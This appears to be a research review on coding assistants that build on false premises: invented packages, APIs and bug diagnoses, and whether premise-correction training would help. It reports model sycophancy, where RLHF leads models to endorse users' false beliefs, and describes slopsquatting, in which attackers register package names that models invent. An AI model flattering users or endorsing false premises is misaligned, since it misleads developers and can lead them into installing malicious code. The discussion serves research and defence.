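# False assumptions in coding requests: does training models to correct false premises reduce invented packages and APIs?

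## What a coding request takes for granted

Coding assistants are programs that write or change software from a person's description in ordinary words. They run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code. The description nearly always assumes things the person does not think to question, such as that a certain library exists, that a function accepts a certain setting, or that a bug has a certain cause. When an assumption is false, the assistant either builds on it or corrects it. Language models also have this trouble with ordinary questions, and researchers have developed ways to train them to correct false assumptions there. Other researchers have measured how often models write code that depends on software that does not exist. The two lines of research have had little to do with each other.

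Suppose that a developer asks an assistant to use the Python package `securehashlib` to store users' passwords safely. The name comes from Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, who offered it as the kind of package that sounds real and does not exist; suppose too that nobody has published one since. One possible reply goes straight to work:

```
import securehashlib
stored = securehashlib.secure_hash(password, rounds=10000)
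```

This looks like competent Python, and it cannot run. Another possible reply is a plain refusal: the assistant answers that it knows of no package called `securehashlib` and leaves it there. That is true, though the passwords are still unprotected. The most useful reply corrects the mistake and does the job anyway. The assistant tells the developer that there is no such package, recommends a real one for the same purpose, `argon2-cffi`, and gives code that works once the developer has installed it:

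```
from argon2 import PasswordHasher
stored = PasswordHasher().hash(password)
```

Real models give all these kinds of reply. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 270 requests that nobody could satisfy. One request named `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which did best overall, described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product. Some replies warn that the package may not exist and then give the code anyway, and Dasu and colleagues count those as failures. They count a reply as a refusal whether it only says no or also goes on to use the real package, so their refusal rate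 doesn't show how often the developer ended up with working code.

### Packages, registries, imports and APIs

A package, often loosely called a library, is a unit of reusable code that a developer installs by name. Few developers write password protection afresh for each website. Most install a package that specialists have published in a registry, a public catalogue from which one command fetches a package. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm. Krishna and colleagues counted 604,814 entries in PyPI and 3,391,235 in npm on 30 January 2025. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, every project must have a unique name and PyPI is open to all Python developers. Almost anybody can therefore claim a name that is still free.

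Installing a package copies it to the developer's computer. A program must then import it with a line such as `import securehashlib`. According to Python's official documentation, *The import system*, Python looks first among the modules (files of code) it has already loaded, then among those built into the language, then through a list of places that are normally on the same machine. If it finds nothing, it stops with an error called `ModuleNotFoundError`. Python doesn't check PyPI during this search, so the error looks the same for a real package that the developer hasn't installed and for one that nobody ever wrote. PyTamaro's *ModuleNotFoundError*, a help page from a computing education project, gives the example `import maths`, which fails because the real module is `math`.

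The natural next step is to install the missing package. If PyPI has no project of that name, the installer reports that it found nothing. If a stranger has since registered the name, the developer gets the stranger's code, which is why attackers are interested in names that models make up. A coding agent, an assistant that runs commands by itself, may reach this step with no person watching, and *PackMonitor* (2026) lists failed builds and disrupted deployments among the consequences. The name a developer installs can differ from the name the program imports, as with `argon2-cffi` and `argon2` above, so an import name missing from the registry is suspicious but not proof that the package was invented.

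An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and parameters that a library offers to other programs. In the first reply above, `secure_hash` would be a function and `rounds` a parameter, a setting that the caller passes in. Models can get these wrong even when the library is real. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), a nonexistent library in Python typically causes a module-not-found error, a nonexistent function an attribute or import error, and a nonexistent parameter a type error.

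The errors also appear at different times. Importing a missing package at the top of a file fails as soon as the program starts, whereas a call to a missing function fails only when the program reaches that line, which may be in a branch that runs once a month. In their survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a class of such errors, in code that parses correctly but crashes when run, perhaps only on certain inputs.

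All of this differs from an ordinary bug. Dasu and colleagues suggest asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is based on. It could repair a sorting routine that stops one item too early, because the algorithm is real and needs only a small correction. But the only way to repair code that imports `securehashlib` is to replace the import with something else.

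### False premises, and why a model may go along with them

A false premise is something untrue that a request takes for granted. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the stock example "How many eyes does the sun have?" and defines the idea formally. It writes a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, and treats a question as a request for the missing part of a triple. The question about the sun asks for the quantity that belongs to ⟨sun, has property, eye⟩. That inner triple is untrue, so any question that depends on it has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise because it only asks whether the triple is true, and the answer is no. The same distinction applies to code. "Store these passwords with `securehashlib`" has a false premise because it assumes that a nonexistent package exists, whereas "Is there a package called `securehashlib`?"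 only asks whether it does.

That small difference in wording can change what a model does. Hu and colleagues asked several large models from 2022 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered that they are, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it answered that they do not. So the model had the fact but failed to use it in its first answer. The test covered only a handful of questions on models that are now very old, and Hu and colleagues note that ChatGPT already handled such questions.

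The gap has reappeared in stronger models under more ordinary conditions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presenting each claim both alone and inside a work request with some background, a required output format and an instruction discouraging extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they came alone and 10.0% when they came inside a task. Of the claims a model corrected alone, it let 19% to 90% pass inside a task, depending on the model. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the instruction discouraging commentary gave models a reason not to correct the claims, and each claim had up to ten task versions, which gave a model several chances to miss it. Still, the results are relevant to coding requests, which are also tasks and often tersely worded.

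Training on human approval can add to the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI discusses an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. The usual training process teaches a model to imitate good answers, then rates the model's own answers using a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably helped to make the model sycophantic, that is, too ready to please and agree.

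Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described when the ratings come from people.) Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score $r$ from their choices. In the most common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

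$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability. If raters lean towards answers that share the user's mistake, those answers get higher scores. Now let $A$ be 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it does not. Under light training of strength $\beta$, the rate of endorsement changes by about $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$, so it rises whenever endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

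To see how often that happens, Shapira and colleagues attached users' wrong beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. None of the prompts involved code. The pull towards endorsement may be at least as strong there when a rater reads the answer without running it, since thirty tidy lines look more helpful than the news that a package does not exist. Automatic tests may not correct this. Dasu and colleagues observe that the standard coding benchmarks consist of tasks that have a solution, and a model trained only on such tasks would never be rewarded for saying that a task rests on a mistake.

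### Premise-correction training and transfer

Premise-correction training teaches a model to point out a false premise instead of answering as if it were true. The simplest of its several forms uses supervised examples. People write questions with false premises, along with good rebuttals, and the model learns to produce similar rebuttals. Hu and colleagues had twenty annotators write 2,365 such questions with explanations, and a minimally edited version of each whose premise is true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" is paired with a version about Bill Gates. Without the true-premise versions, a model could score well by objecting to anything that sounds like a trick.

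Preference training can also teach a model to correct false premises. A person or another model compares an answer that corrects the premise with one that goes along with it and marks the correction as better. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This is the usual preference training procedure, with comparisons chosen to teach correction.

A developer can also write the reward directly. For prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, so that the model trains on $r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$, with $\lambda$ just large enough that training does not make the model more agreeable than it was at the start. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents such an increase, but they leave testing it to others, and the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement. *Ask, Condition or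 Abstain* (2026) has a working reward for a related problem, questions that lack a necessary premise. It assigns a value to each type of answer, such as abstaining or answering definitely while admitting to an assumption, and the score also depends on whether the model has identified what is missing.

Transfer is improvement on a kind of request that was not in the training data. A model trained on questions about the sun's eyes and tigers' eggs would show transfer if it then pointed out that `securehashlib` does not exist. Getting better at the tiger question after training on the sun question would not count, because both are the same kind of question. It is far from clear whether to expect transfer to package names. Almost any model has already learned that the sun has no eyes, so the training need only teach it to say so. To object to `securehashlib` with confidence, a model must also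 be able to tell that a plausible name is missing from a catalogue of more than 600,000, which training on suns and tigers does not teach.

The first of two questions is whether premise-correction training carries over to coding requests, so that a model that has learned to correct false premises in questions about the sun also challenges a nonexistent package, an impossible parameter or a wrong account of a bug. In these cases the mistake is in the request, which is the situation the training prepares a model for.

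The other is whether the training reduces the names that a model invents on its own, which can happen when the request contains no mistake. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. Llama-3.1-8B listed two real packages, `cffi` and `iris`, alongside `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which are not Python packages. A model that always corrected its users' mistakes could still write that list. For the training to help, it would have to make the model less likely to accept any plausible name, including those it generates itself. No known experiment trains a model to correct general false premises and then measures either effect in code, so the evidence on both is indirect.

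## Kinds of false assumption in coding requests and how each can be checked

How hard it is for a model to recognize a false premise depends on what the premise is about. Checking a registry can answer most questions about packages, and reading the manual can answer most questions about libraries, but finding the cause of a bug usually requires running the program.

### A package that does not exist

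A developer asks an assistant to read a settings file with `pyyamlplus`, and the assistant obliges:

```
import pyyamlplus
settings = pyyamlplus.load("config.yaml")
```

*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of coding models that run on a developer's own machine, lists `pyyamlplus` among the names that models invented and that were not on PyPI. In a request with this kind of false assumption, the developer supplies the name, perhaps after reading it in another assistant's answer.

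Looking up `pyyamlplus` in the registry nearly settles whether the package exists, but a model without tools can't do that. It has probably seen the real package, PyYAML, in many files, but its failure to remember `pyyamlplus` is only weak evidence that the package doesn't exist, because most packages on PyPI are obscure. It can honestly say only that it doesn't know the package and that the developer should check.

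### Something missing from a real library or language

Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has a tool called `CountVectorizer` that counts the words in documents. Suppose a developer wants to strip punctuation and asks the assistant to set the tool's `punctuation_pattern`:

```
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import CountVectorizer
counter = CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=r"\W")
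```

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* includes a model's output that passes a nonexistent parameter to scikit-learn. Either checking the documentation for the installed version or running the line, which stops with a type error, reveals the mistake.

Running the code is less help when the developer has misremembered the language itself. Programmers who come to Python from C sometimes ask for the `++` operator, which adds one to a number in C:

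```
count = 0
++count
```

Python runs `++count` without an error and leaves `count` at 0, because it reads the two plus signs as positive signs, not as an increment. A programmer can catch the mistake only by checking the language manual or the result.

Whether a model can get such facts right unaided depends largely on how often they appear in its training data. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each call for one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt stops just before the call, and the model completes it. The benchmark then tests the call on a dummy function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. The researchers also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote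 a valid call for 93.66% of the functions that appear more than 100 times and for 38.58% of those that appear ten times or fewer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better on rare functions. Almost any model has been trained on enough Python to get basic facts right, such as the language's lack of a `++` operator.

A model's probabilities also give some indication of whether a function call is correct. Jain and colleagues scored each call by the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of the function's name, and found that calls with higher scores were more often correct. This is encouraging for names the model produces itself, but when a user has typed the name, the model only needs to copy it, which may raise the probability whether or not the function exists. Jain and colleagues did not test that case.

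### A mistaken diagnosis

A mistaken diagnosis is a user's wrong statement about what causes a bug. A developer shows the assistant this function and explains that it crashes on negative numbers, so the assistant should filter them out:

```
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function crashes when the list is empty, because it then divides by zero. Negative numbers are harmless, and filtering them out would cause more crashes, since a list of only negative numbers, which works today, would become empty.

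Two short runs are enough to check the assumption, because `average([-1, -2])` returns -1.5 and `average([])` fails. A model without tools could reach the same conclusion without recalling a catalogue of packages or APIs, because the code contains everything it needs. In other cases, the cause may be in data the model has not seen, such as a table left with no rows after a filter. An intermittent fault in a large system may take many runs to trace, in which case neither the model nor the developer can be sure of the cause.

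### Vague, incomplete and contradictory requests

Many coding requests go wrong even though nothing in them is untrue. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took programming tasks from two standard benchmarks and wrote versions of each that were ambiguous (having more than one reading), incomplete (missing something the programmer needs) or contradictory (making conflicting demands). One original task asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was removed, a model wrote a function that expected the base area as an input. When the description referred to a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching.

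When a request is ambiguous, a registry, manual or test run cannot show which meaning the developer intended, so the model needs to ask, rather than correct the developer as it would for a false premise. Contradictory requests come closest to belonging in both groups. A developer who wants a list both sorted and left in its original order has two sensible wishes, but the request also assumes that one list can satisfy both, which is generally false.

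Models are not good at noticing unclear requests either. Larbi and colleagues asked them to tell clear descriptions from unclear ones, and they scored between -0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained a small model for a similar job and reached 0.745, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 0.42. Their training examples had vaguer words, a missing condition or typing errors. One example removed the words "in ascending order" from a task to sort a matrix in ascending order by the sums of its rows. A detector of this sort would probably not flag the `pyyamlplus` request, which is short, specific and well formed.

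Unclear requests can also be counted as hallucinations. *Empirical Analysis* examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each of three benchmarks. In two of the benchmarks, it traced more than a third of the failures to unclear tasks. In the third, which had the longest and most detailed prompts, the share was 1.1%. One unclear task mentioned a "Dataset", and the model wrote code for one kind of table while the tests supplied another.

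### Which errors a user's words can cause

Jain and colleagues sort the failed calls in CloudAPIBench into three classes:

- **Wrong existing function.** The function is real but does a different job. One model called `get_application_health` when the task needed `get_deployed_application_health`.
- **Invalid use of the right function.** The call passes an argument that the function does not accept, or omits one that it requires. The same model gave `complete_lifecycle_action` an argument called `LifecycleHookToken`, which it does not have.
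- **Nonexistent function.** The model invents one, such as `get_latest_upgrade_details`.

Of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions, 13.41% were calls to the wrong existing function, 33.54% were invalid uses of the right one and 53.05% were calls to functions that do not exist.

Other researchers define "hallucination" differently. The *Empirical Analysis* starts from a textbook definition, a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, and takes those facts to be existing libraries, their APIs and any context the user supplied. It therefore counts nonexistent packages, functions and parameters as library hallucinations, along with wrong data types, but not plain syntax errors. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which deals with moving code to newer APIs, counts only invented symbols as hallucinations and classes a real but unsuitable function as misuse. The definition can greatly change the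 measured rate. GPT-4o failed on 61.42% of the rare functions, so its hallucination rate is 61% if every failure counts and about 33% if only invented functions do.

None of these schemes records who made the mistake. Lee and colleagues deliberately classify errors by what an observer can see in the code instead of by their cause, so `import pyyamlplus` gets the same label whether the developer or the model thought of it. A hallucination is induced when the user names something nonexistent and the model goes along with it, and natural when the model invents the name in response to a request that contains nothing false. The definition in the *Empirical Analysis* leaves unclear whether the induced kind counts as a hallucination, because code that imports `pyyamlplus` at the developer's request is faithful to the user's context but not to the registry.

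A user's request can cause most of the errors above. Krishna and colleagues tested requests that name fictional packages, and a developer can just as easily ask for a function that does not exist, insist on an imaginary parameter or recommend the wrong real function. Users probably have less to do with missing arguments and wrong data types, since they tend to leave those details to the assistant. The tasks in CloudAPIBench give the necessary imports and a comment on what the call should do, with nothing meant to mislead, so its failures are natural hallucinations and show little about how a model treats a user's mistake.

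### Hard cases of existence

A function may exist in one version of a library and not in another. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) needs a mathematical function that newer versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, offer as `torch.special.i0`. Older versions have no `torch.special`, so the programmer must use a different library, SciPy. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked PyTorch, SciPy and NumPy over 29 versions and found that, depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the functions had appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters.

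Old functions and uninstalled packages can look like invented ones. The *Empirical Analysis* gives four code examples of "imaginary features", but only one uses something that never existed. `tf.Session` was standard in TensorFlow 1, older releases of scikit-learn included `sklearn.externals.joblib`, and `numpy_indexed` is a real package that was presumably missing from the test machine. The study counts code that fails when run, and these three examples do fail, but a model would be wrong to tell the developer that the features were made up.

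The documentation for the right version usually settles the question, but it can have gaps. PyTorch had `torch.Size` from its earliest releases but did not document it until version 2.4, in July 2024. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also installed every version and listed what it contained. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to run the code with the exact version in which the function changed. This can still miss outdated functions, because libraries often keep them working for a while. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports one score that allows such functions and a stricter one that does not.

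Models without tools know a great deal about popular libraries but are poor at telling which versions their knowledge applies to. GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 models that Cipollone and colleagues tested, scored 92.0 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.4 on those that had changed. Stating the version in the prompt did not measurably improve the scores of any model family. If a request doesn't mention a version, its premise can't be judged true or false because information is missing. The assistant should then check the project's list of dependencies or ask the user.

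Some packages are imported under one name and installed under another. OpenCV, an image-processing library, is imported as `cv2` but installed as `opencv-python`, so a request to install `cv2` names the wrong package, while a request to import it is correct. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a study of package names that five recent models invented, does not count a name as invented if it belongs to a real package and appears only in import lines. He does count it if the model also told the user to install it. An earlier edition of the study lacked this rule, and 26 of the 127 names it listed as invented by all five models were correct imports. *Names Can Hurt* may also have counted correct imports as inventions, since its list includes `pkg-resources`, and `pkg_resources` was for many years a module of the real package setuptools.

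Checking a public registry is unreliable when a package is private. A company's internal billing library, for example, exists but is not on PyPI. A stranger can also publish a package under the internal name, and, as Churilov notes, the installer may silently fetch the stranger's version. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* quotes Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, who expects far more hallucination in private code because that code is not in models' public training data. The project's own files and the company's internal registry show whether the package is real. A model without access to either should reply that the package is unfamiliar and that, if it is internal, the model needs to see the code.

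Packages published after a model's training ended are missing from its memory, just as invented ones are. Jain and colleagues show a model writing a nonexistent call when the task needed a function that Amazon had recently released. Researchers can make a similar mistake. Churilov first checked names against lists from 2025, so he counted some packages registered between the lists' creation and his experiment as invented. After he switched to live lookups and corrected the import names, every model's measured rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth.

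Some package names were unregistered when the model wrote them but have been registered since. Churilov compares the package's creation date with the time the model produced the name, and still counts a hallucination if the package came later. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Registries also delete malicious packages, so a name that is missing today may once have existed.

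A package can exist and still not be the one the developer wants. *Names Can Hurt* used a classifier that flagged package names as hallucinated 179 times, counting repeats, and about half of those flags were for names that were on PyPI, including `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`. Most people who type those names want Pillow, `faiss-cpu` and scikit-image, so a developer who asks to install `skimage` is probably wrong about what it is, even though it exists. The classifier relied on suspicious details in the packages' listings and may have wrongly flagged some legitimate packages, such as Mozilla's `taskgraph`.

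### What static analysis catches and misses

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, are an obvious check on model-written code because many programmers already use them. The *Empirical Analysis* tested Mypy, Pyright and a set of rules generated from the libraries' documentation on code from six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models. The code came from three benchmarks, DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, which the study identified by the type of error Python reported.

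The upper figures flatter the tools, because a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. When the researchers went through their 600 failures by hand, they recorded how often Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code, how often the flag pointed to the actual fault, and how often a tool of this kind could plausibly have found it:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught |
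|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is a matter of judgement, though two annotators labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed. The models are now old, so the mix of errors may have changed.

A tool can easily detect missing packages and functions by comparing names with a list. Errors in how data change as a program runs are harder to detect. For example, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two, and a tool that doesn't track the type will miss the error that follows. No such tool can detect faults that depend on the data, an unclear request or a mistake in the test itself. These tools also raise false alarms. Only about a third of the GPT-4 solutions that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error.

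Finding an error did not reliably lead to a fix. The researchers asked another model, o3-mini, to repair the failing programs using the tools' reports. With Pyright's help, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. The researchers also tried to stop three small models from writing invalid library calls by using their rules. On ODEX, all three models invented features somewhat less often, but two gave fewer correct answers.

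A static tool on the developer's own machine handles some of the hard cases because it checks code against the versions and private packages installed there. However, it will also accept an impostor package that somebody has already installed. It checks only the code, not the request, so it can flag a nonexistent package named by the user only after the model has written the import. It usually can't detect a mistaken diagnosis. For example, the version of `average` that filters out negative numbers is valid Python and would pass a type checker.

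## Names given by the user and names invented by the model

Training models to correct false premises applies directly only to induced hallucinations, in which the user supplies the false name. In January 2025, Krishna and colleagues measured these separately from natural hallucinations, in which the model invents the name. They used prompts that named fictional packages to measure the induced rate and prompts that only described a task to measure the natural rate.

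### Requests that name a fictional package

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models, all open-weight except GPT-4o, in Python, JavaScript and Rust. They ran each prompt five times because a model's answers vary. Each ordinary prompt combined a stock phrasing, such as a request for five libraries, with a task, such as connecting to a certain database or parsing XML files very fast. Averaged over the models, the hallucination rate was 14.73% for JavaScript, 23.14% for Python and 24.74% for Rust. Rates varied widely between models. In Python, GPT-4o's rate was 3.52% and that of IBM's Granite-3.0 was 46.15%.

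Induced hallucinations ran at nearly double the natural rate overall. The pattern varied most between models in JavaScript and least in Rust. Krishna and colleagues warn that they ran far fewer tests for induced hallucinations than for natural ones. They expected a more robust study to agree with theirs but did not think it would be of much value. It would be valuable to anyone who wants to train models to challenge false package names, because such training aims to lower the induced rate. The current result is good evidence that a false name in the request raises the hallucination rate, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

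Krishna and colleagues advise developers to name the packages they want where possible, because a model is much more likely to use a package that the prompt names. This tendency helps a developer who asks for `argon2-cffi`, but it can lead to induced hallucination when a developer asks for `securehashlib`, which does not exist. Training therefore has to teach the model to distinguish real packages from nonexistent ones, because a model that only became less willing to use the names it was given would serve the first developer worse.

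The Rust average may also include many names that nobody invented. Rust code refers to packages, called crates, in much the same way as to the modules inside them. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) extracted 48,494 crate names from code by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and found that 22.23% of them matched no known crate. But 45.47% of the unmatched names belonged to real modules that the model had treated as crates, such as `thread`, which is part of Rust's standard library. Without them the rate would be roughly 12%. Even that may be too high, because five of the ten most frequent "invented" names, including `thashset` and `tu32`, are ordinary Rust type names with a "t" in front, which looks more like an extraction error than a model's invention.

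### How often models invent names unasked

The largest measurement of natural hallucination comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which produced 2.23 million package names. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) were in neither PyPI nor npm, and they included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models.

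These are natural rates only if the prompts did not name fake packages themselves, which is very likely given how Spracklen and colleagues built them. Half came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. For the other half, a language model, Llama-2 70B, turned the descriptions of thousands of the most downloaded packages into programming tasks. Neither method was meant to put a nonexistent package into a prompt. A few Stack Overflow users may have got a name wrong, but that could hardly explain hundreds of thousands of invented packages.

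Churilov put the same prompts, unchanged, to five newer models in April 2026. He collected 199,840 replies and checked the names in them against the live registries that November. His results show two rates for each model:

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
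| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on one measure and best on the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The best model in the table has about the same rate as the best of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%). On this evidence, natural hallucination among the leading commercial models fell little over two years of progress in coding. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, however, now does about as well as the commercial models. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training.

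The comparison across the years is also rougher than the matching prompts suggest, because the studies collected package names differently. Churilov takes them from the install commands and import lines in each reply. Spracklen and colleagues also looked for install commands, but these appeared in only 7% of the output. They therefore showed the model each code sample it had written and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original task and asked which packages would help with it. Most of the names they counted must have come from the answers to those questions, and a model may make different mistakes when listing packages than when writing code.

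Smaller models do much worse than the five in the table. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the average to 32.3%. The smallest Qwen model in the test produced 100,896 package names, of which 48,330 did not exist. Developers who run a small model on their own machine therefore face rates closer to those of open models in 2024.

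### Why the same names come back

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented package names are random slips that a second attempt would avoid. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Some invented names are therefore random slips, but the model reliably repeats many others when given the same prompt.

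A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next piece of text. In the 2024 study, high temperatures made hallucination much worse, with GPT-3.5 reaching 31.8% at its maximum setting. Restricting the models to their more probable choices did not help, and the average rate rose slightly. The invented name is often the most probable continuation. When the coding agent in *Names Can Hurt* finds an invented package, it asks the model again at a higher temperature. This approach looks doubtful, because it may get rid of a name the model keeps repeating but also makes new inventions more likely.

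Few of the invented names are simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn each invented Python name into the closest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, and 48.6% needed six or more. The invented Python names included some real JavaScript packages (8.7%), so some errors come from mixing up the two languages. Almost none of the invented names had belonged to packages that were later deleted.

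Models mostly invent different names. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. Yet Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half were one character away from a registered package, so the shared names resemble real ones more than most invented names do. He suggests that the models may have learned them from the same tutorials and forum posts, which sometimes call a package by an informal name, or may all have stretched the same naming convention too far. If he is right, no single company can remove these names by improving the last stages of its training, because the error comes from text that all the companies use.

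### Slopsquatting

Attackers can exploit package names that models invent repeatedly, an attack called slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Slopsquatting is a variation on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype the name.

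In slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes which packages in its answers do not exist, and publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same invented name and installs the package. The malicious code can run during installation. Publishing requires only an email address, because neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, and Churilov estimates that a search for names on the scale of his own would cost about $1,160. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a security researcher published a package under a hallucinated name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software.

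Few such names have been registered. Of the 2,282 distinct names that the models in Churilov's study invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. One carried malware, and npm removed it; two were empty. He did not inspect the other 22, so some may be attacks and others may belong to researchers or to developers who chose the name by coincidence. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

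Churilov's list of names that all five models had invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, one day after he had disclosed it privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. This let him test whether publishing invented names makes them more likely to be registered. Over the following months, one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, or about 1% in each group. The experiment was small and could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to more than 10%.

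Looking a name up in the registry no longer protects the developer once an attacker has registered it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of their study, point out that the name will then pass the check and the installation will succeed. An attacker can also add convincing documentation. Krishna and colleagues suggest comparing names with a list of the packages that existed before the model's training ended, because a model cannot have learned about a package that came later. This would catch most slopsquatted names, but it would also flag every legitimate new package. Training methods that use the registry to label names as real or invented, such as adaptive unlearning, have the same weakness, because an invented name that an attacker registers before the labeling will be labeled real.

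Slopsquatting can also make a false premise true. A request to install `pyyamlplus` assumes that the package exists, which is false while nobody owns the name. Once an attacker publishes a package under that name, the assumption is true and the request is far more dangerous. A model that objects only to nonexistent packages would not object to this one, but one that flags the name as unfamiliar and recommends PyYAML would still give the right advice.

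### What correcting users leaves untouched

Even if premise-correction training worked perfectly on code, the model would have almost nothing to correct in the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues wrote and Churilov reused, because any invented package first appears in the model's own reply.

A little arithmetic shows how much the training could achieve overall. Let $q$ be the share of requests that name a nonexistent package, $I$ the chance that the reply to such a request relies on a nonexistent package, and $N$ the same chance for all other requests. The share of all replies that rely on a nonexistent package is then

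$$R = qI + (1-q)N.$$

Training that lowers only $I$ cannot bring $R$ below $(1-q)N$, and in practice $R$ will stay slightly above that. A helpful correction recommends another package, which the model may also invent, so even perfect correction of users lowers $I$ only to about $N$.

Suppose $N$ is 3%, which is within the range of Churilov's figures for whole replies, and models go along with half of the false names they are given. If one request in fifty names a nonexistent package, $R$ is about 3.9%, and perfect correction lowers it to 3%. If only one request in a thousand does, perfect correction lowers $R$ from 3.05% to 3%. In both cases, the remaining 3% comes from names the model invents by itself. The measurements above don't show how often real developers ask for packages that do not exist, so it is unclear which example is more realistic.

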